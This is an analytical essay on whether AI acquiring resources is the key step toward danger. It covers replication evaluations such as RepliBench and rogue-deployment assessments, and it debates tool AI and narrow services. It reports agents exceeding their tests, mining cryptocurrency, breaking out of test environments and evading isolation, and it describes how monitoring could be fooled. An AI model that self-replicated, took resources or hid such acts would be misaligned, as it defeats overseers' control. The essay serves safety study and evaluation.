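Worry about AI acquiring resources led evaluators to test whether an agent could support itself. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself, and adapt to new challenges in the outside world. METR gave language-model agents 12 tasks related to these abilities, and the agents could complete only the easiest ones.

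METR grouped the abilities because a system with all of them could have wide-reaching effects that are hard to predict. An operator can estimate what one agent might do with one server and a known set of tools, but would find it much harder to set an upper bound on what an unknown number of copies might do with resources that nobody has listed.

Those agents are now of mainly historical interest. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, later built a more detailed set of tests called RepliBench. It covers four stages of self-replication:

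- obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that somebody would need in order to run a copy;
- obtaining computing power, for example by buying it from a cloud provider;
- installing a copy on the new machine;
- keeping access to that machine.

Some tasks also involve money, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

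In a real attempt, an agent would have to complete all the stages in order without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, its chance of completing all four would be 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent. Ten independent attempts would raise its chance of succeeding at least once to about 75 per cent, but only if a failed attempt did not alert anyone. These figures are only an illustration, since the published rates are averages over tasks and the models did not do equally well at each stage.

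The models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. Acquiring resources, the key step in threat models, was therefore one of the easier steps in these simplified tests. This counts against calling it decisive, because a model that can acquire resources may still fail at the harder steps.

The AI Security Institute judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, because the test tasks were simpler than what real replication would require. It added in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that a model could replicate itself or that it would try. At that time, the institute had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves unprompted.

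Later events make that last point less reassuring. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Going outside a test to complete a task does not show that an agent would copy itself, but it is no longer safe to assume that agents will stay inside a test unless told to leave.

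### From replication to rogue deployment

A more recent assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examines whether AI agents inside the companies that build them could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the organization used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the assessment, along with private information about how the companies use them.

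METR organised the evidence under means (the harmful actions an agent can take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to remove.

This assessment treats acquisition differently than the replication tests do. A rogue deployment could run on processors that the company had assigned to other work in the same building, without leaving the company's network or spending any money. Those processors are still outside resources, but the theft would not show up on a cloud bill.

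Evaluators differ on whether replication needs its own test or threshold (a level of capability that triggers further precautions under a safety framework). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) keeps self-replication as one of the seven risks it evaluates. It lists uncontrolled autonomous AI research separately, which makes sense because a system could do dangerous research on its developer's computers without copying itself.

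METR seems to have moved the other way. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, an AI-written summary, describes METR research on agents that replicate outside human control. The researchers thought such agents might earn a lot of money, for instance by exploiting existing markets for scams, and that authorities probably couldn't practically shut down well-hidden groups of them. Yet according to the summary, METR gave a specific threshold for this threat lower priority than tests of adaptation and general autonomy.

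A possible reason for that choice is that an agent that can deal with almost any obstacle can probably work out how to rent a server, but one that has learned to rent a server may be unable to do much else. Broader tests could therefore give earlier warning of more kinds of danger, though they could also miss a less capable system that is good at copying itself, as computer viruses are.

### Is acquisition necessary for danger?

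Calling resource acquisition the key step toward danger could mean that danger requires it, that it is enough to produce danger, or that it is a useful sign of danger. Each claim needs different evidence, and the first is the easiest to refute.

A system can do great harm with the resources it already has. Carlsmith compares some failures to a heat-seeking missile that follows the wrong target. The missile is narrow in what it models and what it can do, and it needs no extra resources to kill people. A trading program with authority over a firm's account can lose the firm's money through ordinary orders. If many firms use similar programs, the losses may spread. Sienicki and Sienicki mention financial algorithms that amplify instability as a familiar kind of technological failure. Müller and Cannon also concede that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

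In cases of misuse, a person supplies whatever the system lacks. The AI Security Institute compared non-experts who used leading language models with others who had only the Internet. Both groups tried to write instructions for viral recovery, a way of producing live virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for the group with the models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20 per cent of the Internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54 per cent of the group with the models succeeded.

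The models in that study were general, but they only had to answer questions. They did not need money, a laboratory or access to anyone's computer. Neither would a program that can only design proteins. Finding the materials and doing the laboratory work would be a real obstacle for anyone who wanted to misuse its designs, but the program's own lack of resources would not stop them.

People may also give a system resources before it has any reason to take them. The AI Security Institute studied more than 1,000 publicly listed connectors that link AI agents to financial tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents carry out actions such as trades and asset transfers, rather than only read and analyse data. A public listing does not show that anyone uses the connector, or that it works as described. But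 the trend suggests that an agent may not have to break into an account if its owner has already connected it to one.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this could become permanent on a larger scale. People transfer important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and finally have no realistic way to take them back. This can happen without any single system seizing anything. They stress that delegation alone does not lead to this result, because people may keep the right to overrule a system or the ability to replace it. Whether they do depends on institutions, so it can't be determined by testing whether an agent can buy a server.

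Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* proposes sorting possible catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. The proposal is useful here because it covers catastrophes that happen without one. It also covers rogue deployments started by company insiders or outside hackers, as well as those started by the AI itself.

A defender of the stronger claim could restrict it to one kind of catastrophe, in which a system that starts with very little takes control away from humanity. Such a system would have to gain control of large resources. It could do that by taking them against its operators' wishes, but also through a series of gifts, purchases and promotions, each of which somebody approved.

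### Is it sufficient?

Acquiring resources is not sufficient for danger either. Suppose an agent needs more processors to finish a data analysis. It asks its user, gets permission and rents a server for an afternoon on the company's card. The agent has acquired a resource, but it has done no harm beyond spending a little of the company's money.

Taking something without permission is more worrying, but it may still do little harm. Carlsmith accepts that some unintended power-seeking is not cause for much alarm, and credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the example of a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys people. He also points out that a system is less of a threat if it doesn't use its strongest abilities to seek power, like a brilliant hacker who tries to gain influence through badly written journalism instead of hacking.

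An AI system that seeks power has to take several more steps before it holds a lot of it. It has to keep what it gets while people, and perhaps other AI systems, try to take it back. Its hacking skills have to be good enough to beat the defences of its time, which may also use AI. Some projects also need things that are slow to obtain or hard to hide. Factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and scientific research can require laboratories and experiments that stolen computing power cannot replace.

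Carlsmith's argument reflects these difficulties by separating two premises. The first is that some AI systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The second is that this behaviour will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, which could be false even if the first is true. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, so the exact figures matter less than his view that the argument could fail at several points after a system starts to seek power.

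The amount of resources a system acquires is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. One administrator's password can let a system do more harm than a thousand rented processors would. And many processors are much less dangerous if the system's objective gives it no reason to use them against anyone.

### Is it a useful warning sign?

The claim that acquisition is a warning sign holds up best, provided the kind of acquisition is specified. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 times, and 10 of those runs would lead to serious harm if nobody stepped in. In all 10, the agent takes outside resources without permission. Of the 990 harmless runs, there are 300 in which it obtains something with permission and 10 in which it takes something trivial without permission.

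| Alarm goes off for | Alarms | Alarms in dangerous runs | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any acquisition | 320 | 10 | 3 per cent |
| Acquisition without permission | 20 | 10 | 50 per cent |

Staff would soon learn to ignore an alarm of the first kind, but every alarm of the second kind is worth investigating. The second kind requires clear records of what each agent may use, and it would not catch cases where people misuse a system or give it too much authority. If five of the dangerous agents learned to hide what they took, it would also miss half of the runs that matter.

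Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak system tries to escape a contained environment, gets unauthorised resources or deceives people, and its developers catch it. He would rather see warning shots early, because weaker systems are easier to correct and researchers have more time to learn from what happened. On this view, the incidents of 2025 and 2026 are valuable evidence about how well current training methods work, even if the damage was limited.

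But he thinks relying on warning shots would be too optimistic. Developers may notice a problem without knowing how to solve it, or may carry on because they expect to profit and think the risk is low. He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

Developers may also fix only the symptom. If they penalise an agent whenever they catch it taking something, they may teach it either to stop taking things or to avoid getting caught. More capable agents will be better at telling which behaviour people are looking for. Carlsmith suggests that the period in which agents grab resources openly could be very short, since an agent's ability to see how more power would help it is closely related to its ability to see how discovery would hurt it.

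Taking resources without permission is therefore informative mainly when it happens. Developers learn something about an agent's training when it takes a server without permission. If a later version leaves the server alone, they still need to find out whether it would leave it alone when it had good reason to think nobody was watching.

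## Whether capable systems can be kept narrow

Developers would have less reason to worry about what agents do when no one is watching if narrower systems could do the same work. An ordinary chess engine will never take over a server, but it can't help design drugs or run a company. Several writers argue that AI could become far more capable and still stay narrow in a way that keeps it safe. They differ on whether to narrow a system's objective, what it models, what it can do, or what it can learn.

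### Services with bounded tasks

The engineer Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, meaning tasks that systems perform for a client. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that no single service needs every skill, and that together they could still do anything a general AI could, because one of the services would be developing new ones. When a client wanted something new, development systems would work out what the client meant, build and test a product, and release a fixed version.

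Each service has a bounded task, a budget and a deadline. Drexler's main example is a translation system, which turns one piece of text into another and is then finished. To do this well, it may need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives, perhaps more than any person does. But if developers train it for efficiency as well as quality, they penalise any computation that doesn't improve the translation. Drexler concludes that pursuing Bostrom's instrumental goals would make such a service worse at its job. He bases this on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, including a small one.

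The efficiency penalty works only if it counts all the resources the system uses, including any that nobody gave it. Suppose a translation scores 95 points with one hour of processor time and 96 with ten, and the penalty is one point per hour. The system ends up with 94 points if it uses one hour and 86 if it uses ten, so it gains nothing from using more processor time. But if it could take the other nine hours from a machine that the penalty did not cover, it would end up with 95.

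Drexler would keep systems narrow by limiting their objectives and what they learn, while letting their world models be as broad as the task requires. Developers can also restrict a system without understanding its inner workings, for example by limiting the information it receives, compressing it into a smaller model, or restoring its original state after every task. He expects companies that use AI services to still want money and power and to pursue both eagerly. He also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks people will probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it.

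### Tools that only answer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a simpler proposal in 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument, compares a "tool" with an agent. Both calculate from their data which action would maximize some quantity. The tool then describes that action and its likely effects to the user, whereas the agent carries it out. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

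This proposal requires only the system's actions to be narrow. If asked how to win more chess games, a tool with a broad world model might well put "rent more processors" at the top of its list of suggestions. This is the plan Omohundro feared, but the operator reads it, sees the price and decides whether to carry it out.

Some critics replied that a system has to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can use only the data it already has and, if more would help, output a recommendation for how to collect it. People could later let the tool collect some data without approval, one field at a time, once experience had shown which approvals were unnecessary.

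### A system that explains

More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a research plan for a "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, such as how likely a drug is to work. People could use it for research or as a guardrail on AI agents. When a chess agent proposed a command, for example, the guardrail would estimate the probability of various harms and block the command if the risk exceeded a limit people had chosen.

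Even a pure predictor can affect the world. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make its forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues propose two main safeguards. They would keep the training objective independent of anything the system does in the real world, and ask the system for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

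The Scientist AI would therefore have a narrow objective (explaining its data accurately) and narrow actions (giving answers), with as broad a world model as possible. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. That would be an attractive property, but any real network only approximates the best solution, and the argument includes no standard for how close the approximation must be for the system to be safe.

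### Keeping three properties apart

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines AGI as a system with high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these and have governments prevent systems that combine all three at a superhuman level. A system with little autonomy is narrow in what it can do without a person, and one with little generality is narrow in what it models and learns. Aguirre defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks, which is not a form of breadth, so the part of his proposal that concerns intelligence limits how good a system is rather than how broad it is.

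Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Developers would report the computing power they use to train and run AI, by a standard method.
- Governments would set hard caps on both, and enforce them partly through security features in the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while those who built more limited systems would get legal protection.
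- The most capable systems would need safety guarantees before anyone developed or deployed them.

He thinks enforcement is practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The essay's website, Keep the Future Human, describes the aim as keeping general capability at roughly the human level, and leaves open the option of going further after a global discussion.

A cap on computing power is a rough way to keep AI systems narrow. A huge weather model could exceed the cap even though it could only forecast the weather. ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during its training, was not exceptionally capable, so a cap that stopped only the strongest systems might well have allowed it. Aguirre's proposal would do more to limit the damage such an agent could cause than to keep it in its sandbox. His liability rule would not cover such an agent either, because it applies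 to systems with superior intelligence.

### Why a planner is hard to make safe

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky within months. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) argues that a tool able to plan better than people would need most of the same parts as an agent: a model of the world, an understanding of what the user wants, and a way to search for plans. It would also need to explain its plans, which Yudkowsky thinks is much harder than it sounds. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by Deep Blue is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence to produce a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check by reasoning whether the protein will even fold as predicted.

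Designers could require plans that people understand, but then the system would be choosing its words for their effect on people. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a system causes a death just by answering a question. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

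Drexler's later work gives a good reply to part of this, arguing that developers can train a system to give good advice without training it to get the advice accepted. Suppose an honest description of plan A has a 50 per cent chance of persuading the user, and the plan is worth 80 points if followed. A misleading description of plan B has a 90 per cent chance, but that plan is worth only 60. If the system scores messages by their expected results, the misleading one scores higher, by 54 to 40. If it instead scores each plan on the assumption that somebody carries it out, A scores higher, by 80 to 60, and misleading the user does not improve the score. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour products whose answers people like to hear.

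The reply does not help when nobody can check the answers. In some fields people can test an answer before relying on it, for instance by making the protein in a laboratory before giving it to a patient. A plan for a company or a war usually cannot be tested first, so users would have to take it on trust. They might then carry out a step whose purpose they did not understand, such as opening an account with a cloud provider.

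### Speed, data and cost

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a perfectly safe tool would lose to an agent in the market, partly because human approval takes time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The incentive to remove the person also grows as the program improves. If an analysis takes nine hours and a person's check takes one, removing the check saves a tenth of the time. If a better program does the analysis in six minutes, removing the check makes the process eleven times as fast.

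Chess has already gone through this change. According to Gwern, when grandmasters began playing "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, they chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

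Drexler expects people to hand over fast, tactical decisions but keep strategic ones, where the stakes are higher and speed matters less. This seems plausible for declaring war or merging two companies. But acquiring a resource is often a small, routine decision, and a busy operator may well let an agent rent its own servers.

Gwern's other argument is that freedom to act also makes a system better at answering questions. A medical trial that reviews its results as they arrive can often stop long before one with a fixed number of patients. Likewise, a system that chooses which data to study and which experiment to run next can learn more from less data. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer, so it should never do worse than a tool. The same reasoning, that extra options never make a system do worse, supports Omohundro's premise about resources. It has the same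 weakness there, since a system with more options may search them badly. Gwern accepts that an agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting does not help.

Many of his examples, however, do not require outside access. A network on a sealed computer can still use an attention mechanism, for instance, to concentrate its computation on the most relevant parts of its input. The argument is stronger for searching the Internet, using other software and running new experiments. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Scientist AI could design good experiments from its probabilities alone. People would still have to run them, so the dispute is again about speed.

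Developers also have a financial reason to prefer general models. Suppose a general model costs 100 million dollars to train and half a million to adapt to each task, while a specialised model costs 5 million for each task. The general model costs less in total once it is used for 23 or more tasks. A company that needs only one product usually pays for access to somebody else's general model instead of training its own, so it may save money on its first task.

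Drexler's own example is an early case of this trend. Google trained one model to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than a model for a single pair, but it performed nearly as well as the best single-pair models. Later multilingual models performed better.

A specialised model can be cheaper overall for a product with very heavy use. If it costs a tenth of a cent per use and the adapted general model costs a cent, the specialised model makes up its extra 4.5 million dollars after 500 million uses. Companies that expect that much use have a commercial reason to build something narrow, and they get the safety benefit at no extra cost.

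### Narrow parts that plan together

On Karnofsky's definition, a programmer can turn a tool into an agent by replacing the instruction that displays the plan with one that carries it out. He saw the separation between these instructions as an advantage, because programmers could leave the second one out. However, someone else could add it just as easily.

The tool itself may even recommend the change. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical user who asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources the user already controls. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anyone else available, so the best plan could be to let the AI carry it out. A user who follows that advice frees the system, much as people might free a powerful chess program to use it for something else.

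Several narrow programs can also combine into an agent, like the automated chief executive Carlsmith imagined. In a chess service, for example, one program might predict how many more games the engine would win with extra processors, another might find the cheapest supplier, and a third might place the orders.

Drexler acknowledges that interacting services could behave like an agent, and says the conditions for avoiding this need more study. But developers can at least see the connections between services and can, for example, put a spending limit on a program that places orders. He also recommends having different systems criticize one another's proposals, because he thinks collusion is fragile. He says collusion is easier when the participants are few or similar, when they can see one another's actions over repeated decisions, and when the scheme can succeed even if some refuse to join.

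The agents that attacked Hugging Face met most of these conditions. Nearly all of the hundreds of agents were copies of one model, they read the same message board, and the attack went ahead although a few refused. The incident therefore doesn't test Drexler's design, which would use different kinds of systems and assign some of them to object. It does suggest that developers won't get his protections merely by running many agents, and launching a thousand copies of one model is cheaper than building a dozen different critics.

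### Where specialised systems still lead

Specialised systems still do best on some problems where the data are not mainly text and the answer has a fixed form. In board games, dedicated engines remain far ahead of language models, which is why Palisade's agents had so much to gain from tampering with the files. Specialised networks are also the main tools for predicting protein structures and have become important in weather forecasting. They are trained on measured structures and decades of atmospheric records, which provide information that a model trained only on text about proteins or storms lacks.

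Systems that work with language and code, by contrast, have become more general. Karnofsky's 2012 examples of specialised tools included Siri and Watson, IBM's question-answering system. General language models now do what both did and much more. Translation, Drexler's clearest case of a bounded service, is now one of many tasks that a single model can do. A dedicated translator is limited to translation by its training, whereas a general model asked to translate is limited mostly by the request. If the document contains an instruction to send an email, a dedicated translator will translate the instruction, but a general model with an email account might follow it.

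A specialised program's lead in one field also gives less protection than it seems to, because a general agent can use the program. A language model that plays chess badly can run a chess engine from its terminal. The engine stays narrow in all four senses, but the combined system plays excellent chess and has the language model's knowledge of servers.

It is hard to say how many narrow products are now general models with instructions and tools. A bank's assistant may answer only questions about accounts, and customers cannot tell from its answers whether it runs on a general model. The AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 financial connectors, which are evidence that developers are building the parts for such products, but not of how many products use them.

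Developments in the past few years partly support both sides of the 2012 debate. Language models became broadly knowledgeable while mostly answering questions, as Karnofsky thought possible. Companies then gave them tools and trained them to act, as his critics predicted, and Aguirre notes that the major companies informally named 2025 the "year of the agent". If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that companies build agents because users want them. It also argues that training models to be effective makes them behave more like agents, whether or not engineers intend it, and cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That example is good evidence that a model with tools will use them in unexpected ways, but weaker evidence about a system that can only return text to a person.

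### What an outsider can check

These proposals would protect people only if somebody could tell whether a system was still narrow. An auditor who does not trust the developer can check some kinds of narrowness much more easily than others.

| Kind of narrowness | What an auditor can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Permissions, network connections, logs of commands | Effects that nobody knew an action had |
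| Learning | Whether the model's weights have changed, and what it stores between tasks | Notes it leaves on other machines |
| World model | The training data, if they cover one domain | Knowledge that a general model has but does not show |
| Objective | The instructions and the training score | What the system learned to pursue |

Limits on actions are the easiest to verify. An auditor can disconnect a cable, try a forbidden command or count the processors in a building. But in OpenAI's hacking test, agents that were meant to be isolated found one another through a shared store of software. An auditor who checked only the list of permitted tools would have approved that store. The store also let agents with fixed weights pass on what they had learned, so checking the weights for changes would not have revealed this.

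An auditor can verify that a chess engine has a narrow world model by confirming that it was trained only on chess. That check cannot establish narrowness in a language model trained on much of the Internet. A correct answer to a question about cloud computing shows that the model has the knowledge, but a wrong answer may only mean that the auditor asked badly or that the model concealed what it knew.

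A system's objective is the hardest thing to check. Bengio and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour in use. An auditor can read the instruction "translate this document" and the formula that scored the translations, and still not know what the system would do with a processor whose use nobody was metering. For now, developers can intend a general model to have a narrow objective, and tests can provide evidence that it does without proving it.

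Karnofsky's tools and Aguirre's caps therefore depend mostly on things that outsiders can inspect. Outsiders can also inspect Drexler's budgets and deadlines, but they cannot verify his claim that a service has no goals beyond its task. The Scientist AI depends most on trust in its training, although an auditor could confirm that it has no network connection and that its training data were fixed in advance. All these checks apply to one installation at one time. If somebody copies the weights of a general model that only answers questions and connects them to a terminal, the auditor's report does not cover the resulting system.
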